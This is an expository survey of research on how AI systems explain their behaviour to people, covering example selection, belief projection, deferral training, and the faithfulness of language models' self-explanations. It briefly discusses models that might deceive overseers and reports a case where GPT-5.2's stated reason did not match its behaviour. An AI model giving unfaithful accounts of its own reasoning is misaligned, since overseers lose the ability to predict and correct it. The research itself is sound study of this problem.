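Chosen examples can teach people something about an AI's errors, but the gains in experiments have been small. People tend to expect an AI to judge as they would, which makes its mistakes hard to foresee. Examples of its typical behaviour do little to correct this expectation, and even people who learn where an AI is weak don't always act on what they've learned.

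### Scoring examples with a simulated reader

Bayesian Teaching is a method for choosing explanations of an AI system, based on the teacher's equation from the pedagogical model. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write it as

P_teacher(x | Θ) ∝ P_learner(Θ | x) × P(x)

Here Θ (theta) is what the person should come to believe about the AI, and x is an explanation that a program could show her. P_learner is a model of how she learns, and P(x) lets designers favour explanations that are simpler or easier to produce. If P_learner is wrong, the program will choose explanations that confuse real people.

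In the barn-or-flagpole experiment, the target belief was the classifier's verdict on one photograph, and the explanation included two example images for each label. Yang and colleagues built their simulated reader from the classifier's own neural network. It compares the photograph with each pair of examples:

belief in "flagpole" = fit to flagpoles / (fit to flagpoles + fit to barns)

Suppose the program tries images of two flagpoles and two barns, and the photograph fits the flagpoles half as well as the barns. The simulated reader then gives "flagpole" a probability of 33%. With four other images, the photograph might fit the flagpoles nine times as well as the barns, raising the probability to 90%. The classifier did call this barn a flagpole, so the second set scores higher. For each photograph, the researchers could choose from about a million such sets, and they used one that scored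 above 80%. This simulated reader is literal, like the simulated viewers of the self-driving car.

Some participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the classifier. To make one, the program hides random parts of the image a thousand times and checks what has to stay visible for the classifier to give the same answer. The same equation applies to these maps if each pixel is treated as a tiny example. In the barn photograph, the map emphasized the weathervane more than the building, which hints at the mistake.

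### People expect the AI to agree with them

In belief projection, a person predicts that an AI will judge a case as they would. To measure this, Yang and colleagues asked people to predict the classifier's verdicts on 150 photographs, without telling them whether their predictions were right. The table compares 76 people who saw no explanation with 66 who saw helpful examples and saliency maps. The last column shows the score a person would get by always recognizing the object and expecting the AI to do the same.

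| Verdicts predicted correctly | No explanation | Examples and maps | Pure belief projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% | 100% |
| When the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% | 33% |

People were also better at predicting the AI's correct answers, and worse at predicting its errors, when they knew the two categories well. Someone who can easily tell a barn from a flagpole doesn't expect an AI to confuse them, but she may be less sure that it can tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier.

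The overall figures depend on the mix of photographs. The classifier was wrong on 100 and right on 50, because the researchers wanted to cover a wide range of its behaviour. This ratio makes it easy to distinguish belief projection from guessing. If the classifier had been right and wrong equally often, someone who always projected her own judgement would score 50%, the same as someone who flipped a coin.

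But most AI systems that people rely on are right far more often than this one was in the experiment. If the classifier were right 90% of the time, and people predicted its correct and incorrect verdicts as well as they did here, the explanations would lower the overall accuracy of their predictions from 80% to 75%. The explanations raise overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 36% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, they would still be worthwhile if missing an error does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm.

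Part of the improvement came from people doubting the AI more in general. Without explanations, people expected the AI to correctly label 85% of the photographs it got right and 67% of those it got wrong. With explanations, these figures fell to 79% and 56%, so people became only slightly better at telling the two groups apart.

Most of this effect seems to have come from the saliency maps. Across all 631 participants, who saw various combinations of examples, maps and labels, the maps made people better at predicting the AI's errors and worse at predicting its correct verdicts. Showing example images made no significant difference to either. Helpful examples worked better than a mix of helpful and unhelpful ones when the AI was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong (p = 0.08).

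The chosen images may have done so little to reveal errors because the simulated reader shares the classifier's network. Images that lead the simulated reader to answer "flagpole" may leave a person still seeing a barn. Its scores predicted which examples would help people when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong. A better model for this purpose would have to represent how people's perception differs from the AI's.

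### What people infer from a single answer

People use language models for thousands of tasks, and often have to guess from a few answers where else a model will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls how people make this guess the human generalization function. The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks from standard AI tests.

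For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. The exceptions followed a pattern that a small language model could partly learn from the survey. Given one pair that changed people's expectations and one that didn't, the trained model could tell which was which 81% of the time.

This model also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, people who see a language model get an easy question about colours wrong expect it to fail a hard chemistry question too, but they learn little about whether it can answer the hard question from seeing it get the easy one right.

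It is sensible to expect a person who can do hard things to manage easy ones, but an AI can fail at easy things and succeed at hard ones. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered a question about consumer spending correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed at another that was almost identical.

As a result, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people give it. Suppose that model A can only do arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees A fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. She then sees B solve a multivariable problem and trusts it with all three subjects. If she asks B the same number of questions on each, a third of its answers are wrong.

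To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's performance:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is how likely the person thinks a correct answer is after seeing the model's answer to another question. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. A user who relies on a model only when she is at least 50% confident has an α of 1, while one who requires 99% confidence has an α of 99.

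Among eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, but the scores at 99% were very close. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best model, the much weaker Alpaca, scored 0.392. At this threshold, the score almost entirely reflects how much people doubt a model on questions it gets wrong. People put the probability that the model would answer these questions correctly at slightly over 60% for both models. The researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

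They also estimated people's beliefs with their trained model instead of asking people about each of the eight systems. Those systems are now several generations old, and current models get most of these questions right. The result is therefore weak evidence about which models people misjudge most today. The argument still applies to any AI whose strengths are uneven in ways people don't expect.

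### Typical examples hide the exceptions

People can get an overview of an AI system from typical cases, which researchers call prototypes. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough and that people also need criticisms, meaning cases that the prototypes don't represent well. In slides about this work, Kim and colleagues explain that people tend to overgeneralize from examples.

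Prototypes can mislead partly because of how they are selected. Suppose an overseer thinks it equally likely that a fifth of an AI's cases are exceptions and that none are. She then sees four typical cases. If someone picked them at random, her belief in exceptions should fall from 50% to 29%. If a program always shows typical cases, her belief should stay at 50%, because she would have seen the same kind of case either way. If she thinks a helpful teacher chose the cases and would have included an exception, her belief may fall close to zero. She will be too confident that the AI has no exceptions if she takes the prototypes for a random sample, and even more so if she takes them for a complete lesson.

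Kim and colleagues' program first picks prototypes that together resemble the whole collection as closely as possible. For each remaining case, it then calculates

gap = average similarity to the whole collection − average similarity to the prototypes

It picks criticisms from the cases where this gap is largest in either direction and favours a varied set. When the researchers tried it on photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in costumes.

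In a pilot study, which Jitkrittum (2017) describes in slides, four people sorted new animal photographs into closely related groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes. They were right 87.5% of the time after seeing prototypes and criticisms, 75% after prototypes alone, 55% after the same number of random images, and 56% after a much larger set of images. With only four participants, the advantage of adding criticisms could easily be due to chance. The study tested whether people could learn about groups of animals, not whether they could predict an AI's mistakes.

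The same idea could help the overseer whose AI system processes invoices. The prototypes of its errors might be misread handwritten amounts, and a criticism might be a printed invoice on which it confused two currencies. Seeing the criticism would give her a reason to keep checking printed invoices. She would also need to know which examples were exceptions, or she might think currency errors were as common as handwriting errors.

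An example that is typical for a model may not look typical to a person. *ProtoSSL* (2026) compares two AI models that use prototypes to interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). People less consistently judged the more accurate model's prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, even though the study used only cases that both models got right. The paper suggests that training a model directly on the diagnoses may favour patterns that help it classify but that people don't see as clear examples.

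In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, people rated automatically chosen prototypes of a racing agent's behaviour almost as highly as ones humans had picked. Good ratings don't guarantee that people can predict what an agent will do, as the comparison of written and video summaries showed.

### Teaching people when to rely on an AI

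Someone who works with an AI may only need to know when to rely on it and when to trust her own judgement, without being able to predict its exact answer. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes a short course designed to teach this.

The simulated learner begins with her own rule for when to rely on the AI. Each example teaches her whether to rely on it in similar cases, and she keeps using her rule everywhere else. The program repeatedly adds the example that would most improve the joint performance of the person and the AI, so the best example to add depends on her weaknesses as well as the AI's. In simulations, accuracy was about 6 percentage points below the best possible when the program had information about where the person makes mistakes, and about 13 points below when it didn't.

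The researchers then tested the course with people who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They could answer each question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The course had nine examples, each from a different topic. After answering each question, people saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have relied on it. They also saw two contrasting cases and some common words from similar passages, and then wrote a rule for themselves.

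Of the 50 people who took the course, 25 wrote the right rules, which named the topics where the AI was good or bad. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that focused on the type of question. For example, someone might write that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. The remaining 11 wrote irrelevant rules. In a second group of 50, who learned from examples chosen by an older method called LIME, only 14 wrote the right rules.

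A third group had no lesson but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The table shows how closely each group's final answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Course | LIME examples | No lesson, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

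People who took the course did significantly better than both other groups on the questions they chose to answer themselves. But they were not good at choosing which questions to leave to the AI. The AI would have scored 46.7 on the full set of questions, so leaving it a random selection would have worked almost as well. Even people who had written the right rules, and could see them on the screen, scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often didn't follow their own advice.

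The third group had an advantage because they could check the AI's answer against the passage before accepting it. They may also have pressed the button to save effort when they already agreed with the AI. People who took the course scored about as well overall without seeing any of the AI's answers during the test.

People who wrote the right rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group. The rules may have helped, but more careful readers might also write better rules and give better answers. The simulated AI was also unusually easy to learn about, because it always succeeded on its good topics and always failed on its bad ones. When the researchers examined a real question-answering model, they found only a few small areas where it was prone to errors.

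### Can AI models stand in for human readers?

Testing every way of choosing examples on people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a 2025 study by De Bona and colleagues as the first to show that language models could reproduce the conclusions of a study of AI explanations. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adapted versions of five earlier studies with people.

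For each study, they checked whether a model ranked the explanations in the same order as people's results did. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They compared rankings because a model can get the size of every effect wrong and still identify the best explanation.

One of the five studies, by Chen and colleagues (2023), tested whether explanations help people use an AI's advice well. Showing people similar cases improved their results, while highlighting the features that mattered to the AI did not. In the barn experiment, highlighting did more to help people foresee errors, but their task was to predict the AI's answer rather than find the right one.

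All 14 models ranked the explanations in Chen's study at least roughly as people had, with an average correlation of 0.67. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because there were only three conditions to rank and a random order would give a positive correlation half the time. For six of the models, the margin of error was wide enough to include no agreement or even a reversed order.

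Kenny and colleagues also found that the rankings are less reliable when explanations differ only slightly in how much they help people, or when a model can do the task well without an explanation. Both conditions are likely with explanations of AI errors. In the barn experiment, the explanations raised people's overall score by only five percentage points, and current models can easily recognize a barn.

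None of the five studies measured whether people could predict an AI's mistakes. A model could stand in for people in such a test only if it shared their tendency to project their own beliefs onto the AI. Kenny and colleagues recommend using stand-ins to complement tests with people, for example by narrowing down the explanations to try in a pilot study. Tests with people seem especially important for explanations of errors, since the simulated reader in the barn experiment could predict which examples would help people when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong.

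## How well can language models explain themselves to people?

The programs described so far mostly choose examples for a simulated reader, and they work poorly when real people learn differently from the simulation. A language model can talk with its reader, so it can ask what she already knows and try again if she is confused. Language models' explanations today help other AI models predict the behavior of the model that wrote them. They seem to help people much less, though there is little evidence on this.

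### Teaching in conversation

In their 2025 proposal for explanation in words, Kim and colleagues call this approach agentic interpretability. Interpretability is the study of how AI systems work. Much of it is "inspective", meaning that researchers open up a model and examine its parts. In agentic interpretability, the model helps people understand it. The approach has three components:

- Proactive assistance: the model offers explanations and suggests what to explore, without waiting for the user to ask.
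- Multi-turn interaction: the user's understanding grows over a conversation, with room for follow-up questions and corrections.
- Mutual mental models: the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, while she builds up her own picture of how the model behaves.

Keeping track of what a user knows can be as simple as recording that she has never heard of gravitational waves. A model with no information about her would have to guess what she needs or explain everything at length.

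Schut and colleagues (2025) taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could also hold a conversation. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and then give her puzzles slightly harder than she could solve alone. Researchers could test whether she understood the program by asking her whether one of its concepts applies to new positions, which would be stronger evidence than a rise in her chess rating.

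Kim and colleagues report no experiments testing their proposal, and they acknowledge its limits. Conversation is an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation, so it may miss important behaviour. It also depends on a cooperative model, so they think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceiving people. Researchers could also combine the two approaches by changing a model's internal parts while asking it to explain how its behaviour changes, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers can see.

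Even a cooperative model may not have accurate information about why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues compare this to native speakers, who form correct sentences easily but struggle to explain the grammar. A model that handles long documents badly may not detect this weakness, and so may not warn anyone. To explain itself well, a model needs both accurate information about itself and the ability to teach it clearly, and most experiments test only one of these.

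### Can a language model play the teacher?

A good teacher works out what a learner wrongly believes and picks examples to correct it. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could do this on several tasks, including teaching fractions. A pupil who thinks that 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/5 is keeping the common denominator, as she would in addition, so she needs examples of multiplication. Other pupils make the reverse mistake and need examples of addition. Ross and Andreas told GPT-4 what kinds of pupil it might meet, and it had to work out from the pupil's answers which kind it was teaching.

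GPT-4 was substantially worse at teaching simulated pupils than a program that explicitly estimated each pupil's misconceptions. The program had an advantage because the simulated pupils learned exactly as it assumed. Ross and Andreas also gave people a partly wrong hint about a mystery function, then asked them to work out what the function did to numbers. Both GPT-4 and the program taught them better than random examples did.

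*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task psychologists had already used with people. A learner travels down a network of linked circles and collects the points in each circle she visits. She knows only some of the links and takes the best route she knows. The teacher sees the whole network and the route she took, and can tell her about one link.

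In one example, the learner scores 4 points and finishes on a circle worth 1. Just before the end, she could have taken a link to a circle worth 3 instead. She would have taken it if she had known about it, so the teacher can infer that she didn't. Telling her about the link raises her score to 6.

An ideal teacher calculates the value of revealing each link:

value = Σ P(what she knows | her route) × points she would gain

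where the sum covers every set of links that she might know. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she doesn't know about a link that would gain her 2 points. Revealing it is worth 1.8 points on average. If another link would gain her 3 points, but there is only a 40% chance that she doesn't know about it, revealing that one is worth 1.2. A teacher in a hurry might skip this reasoning and just point out the link between the two most valuable circles.

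Some people reason about what the learner knows, while others use shortcuts. The ideal teacher's calculation explained the choices of most of the language models better than any shortcut did, and these models came close to the best possible score. Most also did worse on the networks that people found hard.

Harootonian and colleagues then tried an exercise that had made people better teachers. Before teaching, some models had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know. They mostly marked sensible ones, but the exercise did not reliably improve their teaching, and some models taught worse afterwards. Asking a model to list what a user doesn't know may therefore do little to improve its explanation.

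These results don't prove that the models reason about learners. Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could have learned a sophisticated shortcut that leads to the same choices, and they suggest testing models on networks where shortcuts fail. The learners were also simulated and always took the best route they knew.

### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Real people are less consistent than these learners, and language models may not account for this. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose. Given a choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $11, someone who only wants to maximize her average winnings should take the chance at $11, which is worth $5.50 on average, but many people prefer the certain $5.

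The researchers compared the models' predictions with people's real choices in 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choices that maximize average winnings, while people's choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to people's real choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

Teachers who expect too much of their learners may explain too little. The self-driving car experiment suggested that an example that is enough for an ideal viewer may not be enough for people. A language model could make the same mistake if its explanations rely on users to draw every valid conclusion. But Liu and colleagues studied choices between gambles, which are quite different from learning from an explanation, and they tested models from 2024.

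The models did much better at predicting how people interpret someone else's choices. In another task, they saw which set of objects a person had picked and had to infer what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Like the models, people tend to overestimate how rationally others choose. The close match is encouraging for explanation, where the model mainly has to predict what the user will conclude from what it tells her.

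### Can models tell why someone is telling them something?

A user who reads a model's explanation may wonder why the model told her this and not something else. To anticipate what she will conclude, the model needs to understand how people judge a speaker's motives. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models understand this by giving them information from speakers with different motives.

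In the first experiment, two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more there were of one colour than the other. One player had easy pictures, and the other had hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, the player with the hard picture saw either a number the other player had chosen to send as advice or that player's real answer, which they had not meant to share. Advice deserves more caution because the players may be competing, which could give the adviser a reason to lie.

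GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their guesses less after receiving advice than after seeing the real answer. People did the same in an earlier study, but only slightly, moving on average 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards the real answer. The models also relied more on the other player when both would share the reward. When the models reasoned step by step, however, they were much easier to influence than people, moving more than 60% of the way in three of the four cases.

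The second experiment varied how much the speaker cared about the listener and how much he stood to gain. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with a formula for what a speaker wants:

speaker's goal = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

Here λ is 1 for a speaker who cares only about the listener and 0 for one who cares only about himself. A recommendation from a close friend with nothing to gain is good evidence, much better than one from a stranger who will earn $1,000 from the sale. The models rated products recommended by 16 speakers, one for each combination of four relationships to the listener and four sizes of payment.

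The ratings from four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, correlated with people's ratings at above 0.9. Three models designed to reason at length before answering matched people less well, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.86. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, followed the formula fairly well when it received the recommendation itself, but when it advised a user who had received one, its ratings seemed not to depend on the speaker's motives at all.

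The models did much worse on real advertisements. Wu and colleagues gave three models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The models rated the product, how far they trusted the channel and how much the channel gained from the deal. A model that took motives into account as the formula does would rate a product lower when it thought the channel was untrustworthy and well paid. The models' product ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with the formula's predictions, rising to as much as 0.31 when the prompt included a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. The models followed the formula better on short transcripts than on long ones, which is a concern for explanations that develop over a long conversation.

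A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the models were gullible. They may have judged a product partly by how knowledgeable the speaker seemed, which the formula leaves out. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, apply the same idea to teaching. They ask whether models can distinguish a tutor's deliberate correction from a translation the models happen to see, and report that prompts based on a formal model of teaching improve this ability. But the paper can't be relied on as it stands. In one experiment, all 30 correlations it reports for existing models match those of Wu and colleagues to three decimal places, although it describes a different task, and separate experiments would almost never agree so exactly.

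It therefore remains unclear how well language models recognize teaching. The experiments by Wu and colleagues test whether models are suitably cautious about speakers who may be selfish, but not whether a model that trusts its teacher also learns from what the teacher left out, as a pedagogical reader would.

### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

A model's explanation can sound reasonable without reflecting how the model reached its answer. One way to check is to see whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to new, similar questions. Researchers call this predictability "simulatability."

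*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the explanations of 18 models help another AI model, the predictor, to predict their decisions. In a typical case, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. The predictor sees the description and the answer, then reads about a second patient who differs in one or two details and predicts what the first model will decide about him. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results of five predictors.

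The simulatability gain is the increase in the predictors' accuracy when they can read the explanation. Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest increase that was possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the model Qwen 3 32B, the predictors were right 71.18% of the time without explanations and 81.44% with them. They gained 10.26 percentage points out of a possible 28.82, a normalized gain of 35.6%, which means the explanations removed that share of the predictors' errors.

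| Model that explained itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of errors removed | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

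Explanations helped for all 18 models and removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but among the leading commercial models, larger ones did not consistently explain themselves better.

The normalized gain can make a small improvement look large. If the predictors had already been right 95% of the time, an increase to 96.8% would also count as removing 36% of their errors. The gain also depends on who is predicting. Explanations raised accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points for the three weaker predictors, but by only about five for the two stronger ones.

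Part of this difference comes from how often the predictors wrongly expected the model to change its answer. Without explanations, one of the weaker predictors made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and the strongest made it in 17%. With explanations, these figures fell to 20% and 12%. The strongest predictor had less to gain because it made the mistake less often to begin with.

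An explanation can be useful even if the model that wrote it has no special information about itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family (a Claude model instead of a GPT-5 model, for example) that had given the same answer. Explanations from the GPT-5 models removed 35.9% of the predictors' errors about those models, while the replacements removed 31.7%, or roughly nine-tenths as much. The original explanations were better for all five families of models, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, but that most of an explanation's benefit doesn't depend on it.

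The last column of the table shows how often an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although someone who believed the explanation would have confidently predicted that it would continue.

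Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of the errors on average, compared with 43% for diabetes. For some models, explanations of moral choices made the predictions worse. When the models guessed people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if a person's education or occupation changed, but not if their race, sex or age did, so a misleading explanation isn't necessarily an attempt to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant details. The models in these tests had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, so the results may not apply to models that have one.

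### What happens when people make the predictions?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as AI models. Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question, sometimes with its explanation and sometimes without, and predicted its answer to a related question. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. By Mayne and colleagues' measure, the explanations removed only about 5% of people's errors.

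People's confidence rose much more than their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them. An overseer who reacted the same way might stop checking a model whose behaviour she still can't predict. But the study was small, used general knowledge questions, and tested only one model, which is now several years old, so it can't show how much people would learn from a newer model's explanations.

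The volunteers' notes help show why some explanations worked. People predicted GPT-4's answers well when it had stated a rule they could apply to the new question. For example, it had explained that a national programme provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils in American schools. A volunteer could use this to predict its answer when asked whether only a few pupils get lunch.

Other explanations were persuasive but drew attention to the wrong detail. In one case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would also judge police work to be dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. People also often got stuck when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered.

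AI models seemed to benefit far more than people from such explanations. In Hong and Roth's main tests, which covered more questions and three models' explanations, a weaker AI judge gained about 30 percentage points in accuracy and a stronger one about 15. The comparison with people is not exact, partly because the AI judges could decline to guess when they thought they had too little information, so explanations may have helped partly by making them more willing to answer.

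A more direct comparison also suggests that AI judges are poor substitutes for people here. An AI judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions that people answered, and random guessing would match half the time. The large gains that Mayne and colleagues found with AI predictors may therefore be much smaller for human overseers.

### Does the reader think she has heard every reason?

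Neither of these studies measured whether readers assume that an explanation includes all the model's reasons. Suppose a model classifies a patient as healthy and explains that he is under 50 and has normal blood pressure. A second patient differs only in having high cholesterol. Because the explanation doesn't mention cholesterol, a pedagogical reader would infer that the model will classify the second patient as healthy too, but a literal reader would not.

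The same inference could make the self-driving car explanation more misleading. GPT-5.2 did not mention the sex of the people in the road. Someone who thought she had heard the whole explanation would be sure that swapping the men and women made no difference, but she would be less sure if she thought she had heard only part of it.

The predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues may have assumed that the explanations were complete. After reading them, they less often wrongly predicted that the model would change its answer, as we would expect if they took unmentioned details to be irrelevant. But the explanations might also just have made the model's first answer seem better supported, so that the predictors expected it to give the same answer again.

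Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by changing only details that the explanation leaves out. As in the widget experiment, they could vary what readers believe, here by telling half of them that the explanation lists every reason and the other half that it lists only the main ones. If the first group expected fewer changes, readers would be drawing conclusions from what the model left out.

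Both studies also gave readers a single fixed explanation, so they don't show how much a conversation would add. In a conversation, the overseer could ask whether cholesterol would have changed the answer. But she would have to think of asking, or the model would have to detect her assumption that cholesterol didn't matter. The model's reply would also have to be accurate, and its explanations are so far only slightly more informative about its behaviour than another model's guesses.

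## What goes wrong when a machine misjudges whether people are teaching it?

A machine that learns what people want by watching them may conclude too much if it mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching, and too little if it doesn't recognise that they are teaching. Milli and Dragan proved that a robot does better in the worst case if it always assumes people aren't teaching it. In data from real people, such a robot also did at least as well as one that expected teaching, even when people were trying to teach. But assuming that people aren't teaching is also risky, because in some tasks they can't correct a robot that takes their behaviour literally.

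### Why a robot might expect people to teach it

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person being watched is just doing her task. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it, because the robot never sees where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

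They therefore describe the situation as a common-payoff game between a person and a robot. Both get the same reward, so neither can gain by misleading the other, but only the person knows what earns it. Nobody has to tell the person to teach, because a robot that understands her goal earns more for both of them.

In one example, a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

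In this case, the person gains from teaching the robot even though it assumes she isn't teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach the robot anyway.

If people do teach, a robot could learn more by expecting it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulates a cook who wants soup and a robot helper that initially believes she wants salad. She can't tell it which she wants, but she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects teaching infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it helps her make soup. A robot that doesn't expect teaching sees the same actions and gets the recipe wrong.

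With four possible recipes, a simulated cook who taught and a robot that expected teaching made the right meal 97% of the time. When the cook ignored what the robot would infer and the robot read her literally, they succeeded 46% of the time. The advantage depends on the cook being fairly consistent. When she chose her actions much more erratically, the success rates fell to 29% with teaching and 24% without it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar benefit in larger games.

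The simulated people teach exactly as the robot expects, and the comparison changes both the person and the robot at once, so it doesn't show what happens when the robot is wrong about the person.

### A theorem about the two mistakes

Milli and Dragan compare all four combinations. H₀ is a person who just does the task, and R₀ is a literal robot, which assumes that she is H₀. H₁ is a person who teaches the literal robot, and R₁ is a pedagogical robot, which assumes that she is H₁. U is the payoff that a pair earns on average, over all the goals the person might have. The theorem is:

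U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best possible response to H₁, so no other robot does better with her.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ has changed her behaviour to suit R₀, and the change at least does no harm.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best possible response to H₀.

It follows that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogical robot with someone who isn't teaching.

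In the example of the robot that watches someone walk to her destination, grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. The robot then has an errand of its own. It earns 10 points for taking a shortcut across the grass if grass is allowed, but loses 20 if it isn't. Taking the pavement earns 6. The robot can also ask first whether grass is allowed, in which case it loses 1 point but finds out for certain.

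Both robots take the shortcut if they see her cross the grass. If she keeps to the pavement, the pedagogical robot concludes with certainty that grass is forbidden and goes around it. The literal robot still assigns a one in three chance to grass being allowed, so it asks.

| Person | Robot | Points if grass is allowed | Points if it is forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogical | 10 | 6 | 8 |
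| Teaching | Literal | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Just walking | Literal | 9.5 | 5 | 7.25 |
| Just walking | Pedagogical | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The literal robot asks a needless question when the person is teaching and grass is forbidden. If she is just walking, the pedagogical robot gives up a shortcut it could have taken, because she happens to use the pavement half the time.

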